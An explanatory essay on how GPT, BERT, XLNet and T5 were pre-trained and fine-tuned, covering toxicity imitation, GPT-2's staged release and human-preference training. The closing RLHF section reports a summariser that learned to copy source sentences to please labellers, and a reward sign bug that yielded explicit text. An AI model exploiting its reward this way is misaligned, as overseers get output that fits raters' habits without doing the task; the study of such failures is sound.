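# How GPT, BERT, XLNet and T5 were trained, and how each shaped later AI safety work

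## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the three kinds of Transformer

GPT, BERT, XLNet and T5 are language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text which words tend to appear where. OpenAI released GPT in June 2018, and Google released BERT that October. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, followed in June 2019, and Google's T5 in October 2019. Each model was trained in two stages, a long one on unlabelled text and then a short one on a smaller dataset for a particular task. They differ mainly in the exercise used in the long stage. GPT predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), BERT fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, XLNet predicts tokens in shuffled order, and T5 treats every task as taking in text and producing text.

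### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT's has 30,000 and T5's has 32,000. GPT's comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a longer piece, 40,000 times in GPT's case. Common words stay whole, while rare ones are split into parts. If every word of the example stays whole, the sentence has six tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT), and does all its computation on these vectors.

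Given "The bank raised its", a model that predicts the next token computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability distribution, a set of positive numbers that sum to one. For example, "rates" might get 0.4, "prices" 0.1 and "eyebrows" 0.001. The training text supplies the right answer, here "rates", so nobody has to label anything. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Here the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. It would have been about 2.3 if the next token were "prices" and 6.9 if it were "eyebrows". The program adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of text.

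Losses for single tokens add up to a loss for the whole text, because the probability of a text is a product:

p(The bank raised …) = p(The) × p(bank | The) × p(raised | The bank) × …

Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of that loss. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its training books. This corresponds to an average loss of 2.9, or about as much uncertainty as choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

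BERT, XLNet and T5 use the same loss, but they differ in which tokens the model predicts and which other tokens it can use to predict them.

### Attention as a weighted look-up

Before the Transformer, most neural networks for text were recurrent. They read one token at a time and carried a running memory forward, which made training slow and links between distant words hard to learn. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence and proposed the Transformer, a design for machine translation in which attention lets any token draw on any other in a single step.

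An ordinary look-up in a dictionary finds the one key that matches and returns its entry. Attention returns a blend of all the entries, weighted by how well each key matches. From every token's current vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each token in the sentence, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d (without which long vectors could give scores so large that learning stalls), and applies softmax. The results are weights, and the new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

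new vector for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Suppose the scaled scores for "bank" are 2 for "rates", 1 for "raised" and for "bank" itself, and 0 for the other three tokens. Softmax gives "rates" a weight of 0.47, "raised" and "bank" 0.17 each, and the rest 0.06 each. Nearly half of the new vector for "bank" then comes from "rates", the word that shows this is a bank that lends money.

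A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer runs several such look-ups in parallel, called "heads" (GPT has twelve per layer), and then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. The model also needs a signal for each token's position, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on word order.

### How the mask separates the architectures

The attention described so far lets a token attend to the tokens after it. A mask can prevent this by setting chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In the grids below, each row is a token that the layer is updating, and the columns are "The", "bank", "raised" and "its", from left to right. An x marks a token that the row's token may attend to. In the last grid, "The bank" is the input and "raised its" is the output.

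```
            Encoder      Decoder      Encoder-decoder
The         x x x x      x . . .      x x | . .
bank        x x x x      x x . .      x x | . .
raised      x x x x      x x x .      x x | x .
its         x x x x      x x x x      x x | x x
```

An encoder uses the full grid, so every token can attend to the tokens on both sides. This suits a model that has to judge a finished text, but such a model cannot learn by predicting the next token, because each token can already attend to the one that follows. A decoder uses the triangle, which lets it generate text. Its row for "raised" includes nothing later, so the model can use that row to predict "its", add the prediction to the text and continue from there. However, earlier tokens cannot draw on later context. With the scores invented above, "bank" in a decoder can divide its attention only between "The" (0.27) and itself (0.73).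 Later tokens can still combine information from "bank" and "rates", but the vector for "bank" remains ambiguous between a financial bank and a riverside.

An encoder-decoder, the original Transformer's design, lets each input position attend to the whole input and generates the output from left to right. It usually has two separate stacks of layers, and the lower left block of its attention mask represents an extra step in which the decoder attends to the encoder's results. A single stack can use the same mask, in which case it is called a prefix language model.

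Comparing GPT with the smaller BERT gives some indication of how much the mask matters, because Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, matched the model's size to GPT's and describe the two designs as nearly identical apart from the mask. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of tests of sentence understanding, against GPT's 75.1. But it also had a different training task and more text, so the difference in scores cannot all be attributed to the mask.

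*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020), the T5 paper, reports a cleaner test. It compares a decoder and a prefix language model with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same text and the same task, so that they differed only in how much of the input each position could see. The decoder scored 74.7 on GLUE and the prefix model 81.8. The gap was wider on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage. The decoder got 61.1 per cent of answers exactly right and the prefix model 78.9 per cent. A full encoder-decoder did better still, with 83.3 on GLUE and 80.9 per cent on SQuAD, using twice the weights but about the same computation. These were small models, fine-tuned for each task, and the ranking may not hold for the far larger decoders that people now prompt without fine-tuning.

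### From word vectors to the two-stage recipe

The first reason to learn from unlabelled text is that labels are expensive. Wankmüller (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*, quotes a 2016 rule of thumb that a deep network needed around 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable results, which is more than most projects have. In the years before GPT, the usual remedy was word vectors. Researchers computed a vector for each word from the words that appeared near it in a large body of text, then used these vectors as the first layer of a network whose other layers were trained from scratch.

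Standard word vectors, such as GloVe, give each word one vector, whatever the sentence. The survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) illustrates the problem with "bank", whose two senses ought to have separate vectors. To address this, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained two recurrent language models on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word, and took each word's vector from the internal states of both. In GloVe, the neighbours of "play" include "game", "football" and "multiplayer". With ELMo, a "play" on Broadway is close to a sentence about actors and their roles, while a fielder's "play" in baseball is close to one that praises an athlete's hitting and all-round play.

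ELMo's vectors improved on the best previous results in all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. They also reduced the need for labelled data. On one task, finding who did what to whom, a model with ELMo trained on 1 per cent of the data did about as well as a model without it trained on 10 per cent. But ELMo was still an add-on to a separate network built for each task, and its weights stayed frozen while that network learned.

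Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, kept the language model and trained all of it further. Their method, ULMFiT, has three steps:

1. Train a recurrent language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue the same next-word training on text from the target task, such as film reviews.
3. Add a small classifier on top and train the whole with labels.

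With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews for the middle step, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. An overly aggressive final step wipes out what the model learned from Wikipedia, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To counter it, Howard and Ruder made smaller updates to the lower layers and trained only the top layer at first, then added the layers below it one at a time. So researchers already knew that later training could erase earlier learning before any of the four Transformers existed.

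GPT combined this two-stage recipe with a Transformer decoder, and the names of the stages are still used. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses unlabelled text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a chosen reward. A base model is one that has been pre-trained but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

Pre-training helps most when labelled examples are scarce. Raffel and colleagues measured its effect by also training their standard model without it. The model's GLUE score fell from 83.3 to 66.2, and its share of exact answers on SQuAD fell from 80.9 to 50.3 per cent. Its score for translating English to French hardly changed (39.8 in both cases), because that task has so many examples of its own.

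Pre-training also takes far more computing than fine-tuning. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports that pre-training the large model took about five and a half days on 512 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, which Google rents out, to fine-tune BERT for any of the tasks in their paper. One pre-trained model can therefore serve many purposes, and people who couldn't afford to build it can still alter it.

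### The models in order

The sequence also includes GPT-2, a larger GPT, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes its training text, a collection of web pages called WebText. Size in the table means the number of parameters, the adjustable weights. The GPT paper lists the model's layers and dimensions but not its total number of parameters. University lecture slides on that paper give the usual figure of 117 million for GPT, and 1.5 billion for GPT-2.

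| Date | Model | Architecture | Pre-training objective | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | Decoder | Next token | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 unpublished books | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | Encoder | Hidden tokens, from both sides | BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) | 110 and 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Decoder | Next token | WebText: 40 GB from millions of web pages | 1.5 billion |
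| June 2019 | XLNet | Single stack; the mask follows a shuffled order | Tokens in shuffled order | BooksCorpus, Wikipedia, news and web text: 32.9 billion tokens | Similar to the larger BERT |
| October 2019 | T5 | Encoder-decoder | Missing runs of tokens, written out as text | C4: about 750 GB of cleaned web pages | Up to 11 billion |

The size of the largest model grew nearly a hundredfold in sixteen months, while the training text shifted from books to the open web. Comparing two rows therefore mixes the effect of the training objective with the effects of scale and data, unless an experiment held scale and data fixed.

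### Safety work and grades of influence

Some safety work changes the language model itself, by filtering its pre-training text, fine-tuning it towards replies that people prefer, or teaching it to decline harmful requests. Other safety work leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks prompts or replies, typically with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels them as safe or unsafe. GPT, BERT, XLNet and T5 are relevant to both kinds of work, but "influence" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

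The clearest case is reuse, where someone directly takes a part such as trained weights, a vocabulary or a dataset. To compare XLNet fairly with BERT, Yang and colleagues trained one version of XLNet on BERT's two text collections with BERT's settings. Reuse is easy to document because researchers normally name the part in their paper.

Adoption is a looser connection, in which developers take up a method and build their own version of it, as GPT's developers did with pre-training and fine-tuning. The evidence to look for is a citation of the earlier method. Radford and colleagues, for example, name ULMFiT and a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le as the closest earlier work.

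Two methods can resemble each other mathematically without one being descended from the other. Raffel and colleagues remark that XLNet is somewhat like an encoder-decoder whose two halves share their weights, but XLNet's designers arrived at it through earlier models that predict in arbitrary orders. Such a resemblance is no evidence of influence, but it can still be useful because a weakness in one method may also appear in the other.

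## GPT: predicting the next token

The product formula behind GPT's pre-training exercise follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of b given a is p(a, b) divided by p(a), so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b | a). Applied to a text, this separates the first token from everything after it. Applying it again to the remainder separates the second token, and so on to the end:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

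This left-to-right factorisation is exact and requires no assumptions about language, so a model that can assign a probability to the next token can assign one to any text. Factorising in any other order would also be exact, but a decoder generates text from left to right, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Here is the calculation for "The bank raised its rates.", with the full stop as the sixth token. The probabilities are invented.

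| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| The | bank | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| The bank | raised | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| The bank raised | its | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| The bank raised its | rates | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The bank raised its rates | . | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The probabilities multiply to about 1 in 42 million, and the losses add up to 17.5. The average loss is 2.9 per token, about what GPT reached on its training books. Most of the loss comes from "bank" and "raised", because a sentence that begins with "The" could continue in very many ways.

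In the GPT paper, Radford and colleagues write the objective as a sum of logarithms:

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here u is the training text, Θ is the model's weights and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. L₁ is the total loss with its sign reversed, so training maximises it. The formula differs from the exact factorisation only in limiting the context to k tokens. GPT trained on stretches of 512 tokens, and because the mask hides later tokens, a single pass over a stretch gives a prediction at every position. Each update used 64 stretches, or about 33,000 tokens, and training went through the 7,000 books 100 times. Radford and colleagues considered the books' long unbroken passages crucial. ELMo's corpus was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph leads to another.

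### Fine-tuning with a new output layer

The pre-trained model outputs probabilities for tokens, but most language tasks in 2018 called for a label, such as whether a film review was favourable. To get one, Radford and colleagues ran the review through the model's twelve layers and took the final vector for the last token, hₘ. In a decoder, that is the only position that can attend to the whole text. A new linear layer, the matrix W, turns the vector into one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

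P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) = softmax(hₘ W)

With two labels, W contains 768 × 2 = 1,536 numbers, a tiny addition to the 117 million already in the model. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new weights and the old ones. The objective for the labels, L₂, is the sum of log P(y | x) over the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues also kept next-token prediction going on the same examples, at half weight:

L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, with λ = 0.5

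The extra term penalises the model if it gets worse at predicting text while it learns the labels. Radford and colleagues write that it improved generalisation and sped up training, but in their own comparison the average score was 74.7 with the term and 75.0 without it. The term helped on four of the eight tasks and hurt on the other four. They suggest that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones don't, although the term also helped on RTE, an entailment test with only 2,490 examples.

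Some tasks involve two or more pieces of text, whereas GPT had only ever seen continuous prose. Earlier systems added task-specific networks to deal with this. Radford and colleagues instead rearranged the input into a single sequence, with a new delimiter token between the parts:

- **Entailment** asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The input is the first sentence, the delimiter and the second sentence, for example "The bank raised its rates", delimiter, "Borrowing became cheaper".
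- **Similarity** has no natural order, so the model processes both orders separately. The program adds the two final vectors before the linear layer.
- **Multiple choice** uses one sequence per answer, made up of the passage, the question, the delimiter and that answer. The linear layer gives each sequence a single score, and softmax compares the scores. (Reward models, which score replies for how much people would like them, later used the same kind of single-number output.)

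Fine-tuning usually needed only three passes over the labelled data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a quarter of the peak used in pre-training.

The resulting models beat the best previous results on nine of twelve datasets, including some set by combinations of several models. GPT scored 72.8 on GLUE, where the previous best was 68.9. (Devlin and colleagues give GPT a score of 75.1, which leaves out one of GLUE's tests.) On the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6 to 86.5 per cent. On RACE, a set of school reading exams, it rose from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent. On RTE, GPT did worse than an earlier recurrent model, scoring 56.0 per cent against 61.7.

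Radford and colleagues also tested where the gains came from. Each additional pre-trained layer they copied into the model for a new task helped, and copying all of them added up to 9 per cent on MultiNLI, a large entailment dataset. Pre-training contributed more than the architecture did. Without it, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, whereas replacing the Transformer with a recurrent network but keeping the pre-training lowered the score only to 69.1.

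### From output layers to prompts

The GPT paper also contains an early form of prompting. To classify a film review without fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". For reading questions, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. These methods worked better as pre-training went on, which suggested that the model was learning the tasks as a by-product of predicting text.

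GPT-2 was built around the idea that a model can learn many tasks by predicting text. A system that performs many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), and the task can itself be written as text. A translation example becomes one sequence containing the instruction "translate to French", an English passage and its French translation. Predicting the French part is ordinary next-token prediction, so a model that predicted the whole sequence perfectly would also translate perfectly. Radford and colleagues caution in the GPT-2 paper that this guarantees nothing about real training, which never reaches perfect prediction. They speculated that a large enough model would get part of the way, because web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a Canadian politician's remark in French and then translates it.

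The results were uneven. Adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article made GPT-2 produce something like a summary. Removing the prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points, but even with it, the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. In French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. GPT-2 did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 55 out of 100. That matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

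GPT-3 used much the same training method at over a hundred times the size, with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it in three ways, none of which changed the weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt typically adds between 10 and 100, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

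| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 equalled or beat fine-tuned models on TriviaQA that also had to answer from memory. On most tasks, larger models benefited more from examples. GPT-3 still struggled with some entailment tests and with RACE, on which the original GPT had done well after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training.

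The change from fine-tuning to prompting matters as much for safety as the scores do. A fine-tuned GPT classifier can output only the labels its developer chose, while a prompted model can output any text, and whoever writes the prompt sets the task.

### Imitating harmful text

Next-token training rewards a model for matching its training text, whatever that text contains. Suppose that after a certain opening, 90 per cent of the continuations in the training data are civil and 10 per cent are insults. A model that gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47, so training would raise its probability of insults back towards 0.1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, regardless of whether the continuations are true, kind or dangerous.

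The prompt then determines which part of the training data the model imitates. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of whatever text came before. This is why adding "TL;DR:" after an article can produce a summary, and also why an abusive opening is likely to get an abusive continuation.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training collection, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, an automated scorer of online comments, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25.

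| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (small version) | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |

The right-hand column is the more worrying one. If a prompt has an even chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 independent tries, the chance on each try is under 3 per cent, so the column does not mean that half of all continuations were toxic. That rate is still high for a product with many users. GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2 despite being far larger, as one would expect if the models were reproducing similar data.

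Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training data. Perspective API rated 4.3 per cent of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Further training gave stronger evidence that the data was responsible. GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts fell from 48 to 23 per cent after more next-token training on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77 per cent after the same amount of training on toxic ones. Blocking a list of swearwords lowered it only to 43 per cent, since a sentence can be toxic without containing any of them.

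These figures depend on Perspective API, which is an imperfect scorer. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 GPT-2 samples by hand and agreed with it on 80. They also cite research showing that such tools overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention minorities.

Base models still behave this way. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, tended to answer offensive prompts with offensive text, with toxicity probabilities that sometimes exceeded 98 per cent. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did so much less, but still did sometimes. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four small instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and 34 to 40 per cent of their replies were toxic. Neither result can be assumed to hold for today's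 leading models, which are far larger and have had much more safety training. Researchers also still use the 2020 prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives reasoning models 1,200 of the toxic ones, with standing instructions that ask for toxic text, forbid it or just tell the model to continue.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI worried more about deliberate misuse of GPT-2 than about accidental toxicity. When it announced the model on 14 February, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. (The announcement says 117 million, a counting error that OpenAI later corrected.) It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could build their own copy, but argued that a delay would still give everyone else time to prepare.

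In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release", meaning it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects at each step. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Four outside institutions worked with the larger models in the meantime.

Their findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had then selected. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. In a later test without hand-picking, the three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, in order of size. OpenAI's final announcement gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. *Release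 Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) adds that many readers noticed errors in the articles but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements, and the model produced consistent propaganda for each. This matters for the release decision because anyone with a model's weights can do the same, and a developer cannot take back published weights. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own.

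OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases. They note that state-backed groups would be hard to observe. Staged release may have prevented some misuse, or the danger may have been small anyway. Forum monitoring cannot show which, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

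Many academics reacted negatively from the start, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). They thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention. The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special was weak. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) pointed out that it cut the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 99 to 8.6.

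A more serious objection was that secrecy burdened the wrong people. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that it would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from building a copy. The second half of that prediction is hard to dispute, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen of Brown University, who rebuilt the model, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's later tests undercut part of Cohen's argument, because a detector based on a relative of BERT outperformed one based on GPT-2. OpenAI had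 also published large samples of GPT-2's text in May for others to study.

Staged release had more lasting effects as a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the approach had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might give later projects an alternative to publishing everything at once. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had already done something similar with Grover, their generator of fake news. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credits the GPT-2 decision with starting the 2019 debate about when AI researchers should hold back their work. OpenAI went further with GPT-3, keeping the weights private and selling access through an online service. When OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for another language model with downloadable weights, Lawfare described the wider turn towards open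 models as sudden and significant.

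## Reward models and training on human preferences

Next-token training makes a model imitate its data, good or bad. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI also used people's judgements of the model's own output to guide training. They asked labellers to choose between replies from GPT-2 and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write replies that the reward model scored highly. The procedure later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

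Much of the method came directly from GPT. Both networks started from GPT-2's trained weights, and the paper cites the original GPT for how it attaches the reward model's output layer. The use of human comparisons follows 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used them to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point follows work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

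### From comparisons to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for four tasks. In two, it continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Success at any of these tasks is hard to measure with a program, but people can judge the results.

For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote four replies and a labeller picked the best. In an earlier version of the study, labellers rated replies from 1 to 10, but even good labellers used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the model changed.

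The reward model is a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer. Like GPT's output layer for multiple-choice questions, this layer turns the final vector into a single score. The score for a reply y to a prompt x is written r(x, y). The final vector in this version of GPT-2 has 1,280 numbers, so the new layer adds only about 1,280 weights, which start out random.

Softmax converts the four scores into probabilities. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pre-training, with replies in place of tokens:

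loss = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

Here y_b is the reply the labeller chose. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first reply gets a probability of 0.61. The loss is 0.49 if the labeller chose that reply and 1.49 if the labeller chose the second. Adding the same amount to all four scores does not change these probabilities or the loss, so Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on GPT-2's replies.

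### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, π, here a language model that starts as a copy of the original model, ρ. The policy reads a prompt, writes a reply and receives a reward. Because the policy picks discrete tokens, the training program cannot directly calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the reward. Instead it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps, making replies more likely if they earned more reward than expected and less likely if they earned less. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO on two million replies.

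The reward combines the reward model's score with a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, grows as the policy makes a reply more probable than the original model did, and β sets its strength. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

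Suppose the task is to continue "The bank raised its rates." cheerfully, and β = 0.1. The table uses invented numbers for two possible replies partway through training.

| Reply | Score r | Probability under ρ | Probability under π | log(π/ρ) | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cheered. | 1.5 | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Joy joy joy | 2.0 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 13.8 | 0.6 |

The first reply has three tokens. Their probabilities are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.5 under the original model, and 0.04, 0.2 and 0.5 under the policy. The policy is 20 times as likely to write each of the two words and no more likely to write the full stop, so the logarithm is 3.0 + 3.0 + 0 = 6.0. "Joy joy joy" gets the higher score from the reward model, but its probability has risen a millionfold, and the penalty more than cancels its advantage. (The penalty is a sum over tokens and need not fall on them evenly.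 Later work on refusals found that most of the change was in the first few tokens.)

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's replies varied, because a policy that puts all its probability on one reply is penalized heavily. It also keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model's scores are valid, since the reward model learned from GPT-2's replies and may be badly wrong about very different text. In the two style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

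A bug during the project showed that the penalty does little to control the content of a reply. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the model's output close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent prose, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

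### The best possible policy

The KL penalty makes it possible to write down the policy that training aims for. For a single prompt, the average reward is

Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ_y ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

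π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The average reward then becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

The ideal result is the original model with each reply's probability reweighted according to its score. At β = 0.1, if one reply scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the scores as evidence about what people want. As β approaches zero, the prior matters less and the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring reply.

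Actual training may stop well short of this ideal. In a test with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum. Their model was still significantly short of it after two million replies, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why a decoder fits and BERT does not

The penalty requires the probability of a whole reply under two models. GPT predicts each token from the ones before it, so the log-probability of a reply is exactly the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The policy also has to write the replies, which a decoder does using the same next-token predictions.

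BERT estimates a hidden token from the text on both sides, and multiplying these estimates does not give the probability of a text. In a language with only two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with a probability of ½, each word reveals the other, so a perfect BERT would give every hidden word a probability of 1. The product would be 1 for each text, and the two would add up to 2. GPT predicts each word from the words before it, which gives each text the correct probability, ½ × 1 = ½.

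An encoder could still act as the reward model, because a reward model only has to score a finished reply. But it cannot directly replace the policy. Korbak's thesis on preference training mentions BERT only to exclude it as less relevant.

### What the labellers rewarded

The style tasks needed little data. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuation to the original's in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference.

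Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for summaries, and kept collecting them as the policy changed. The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting model's summary to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

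The model's summaries beat human-written ones but lost to the first three sentences of the source, so it was probably not summarising very well. It had learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news, though it skipped greetings and other preambles. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, 26 and 29 respectively were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

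Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy. The agreement rates suggest that labellers and researchers wanted different things. Two authors picked the same best reply out of four about 61 per cent of the time, for both cheerful continuations and Reddit summaries. An author and a labeller agreed only 44 per cent of the time on the continuations and 38 per cent on the summaries, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The same pool of labellers was used for training and the final tests, so the high preference rates may partly reflect how well the model had fitted their habits.

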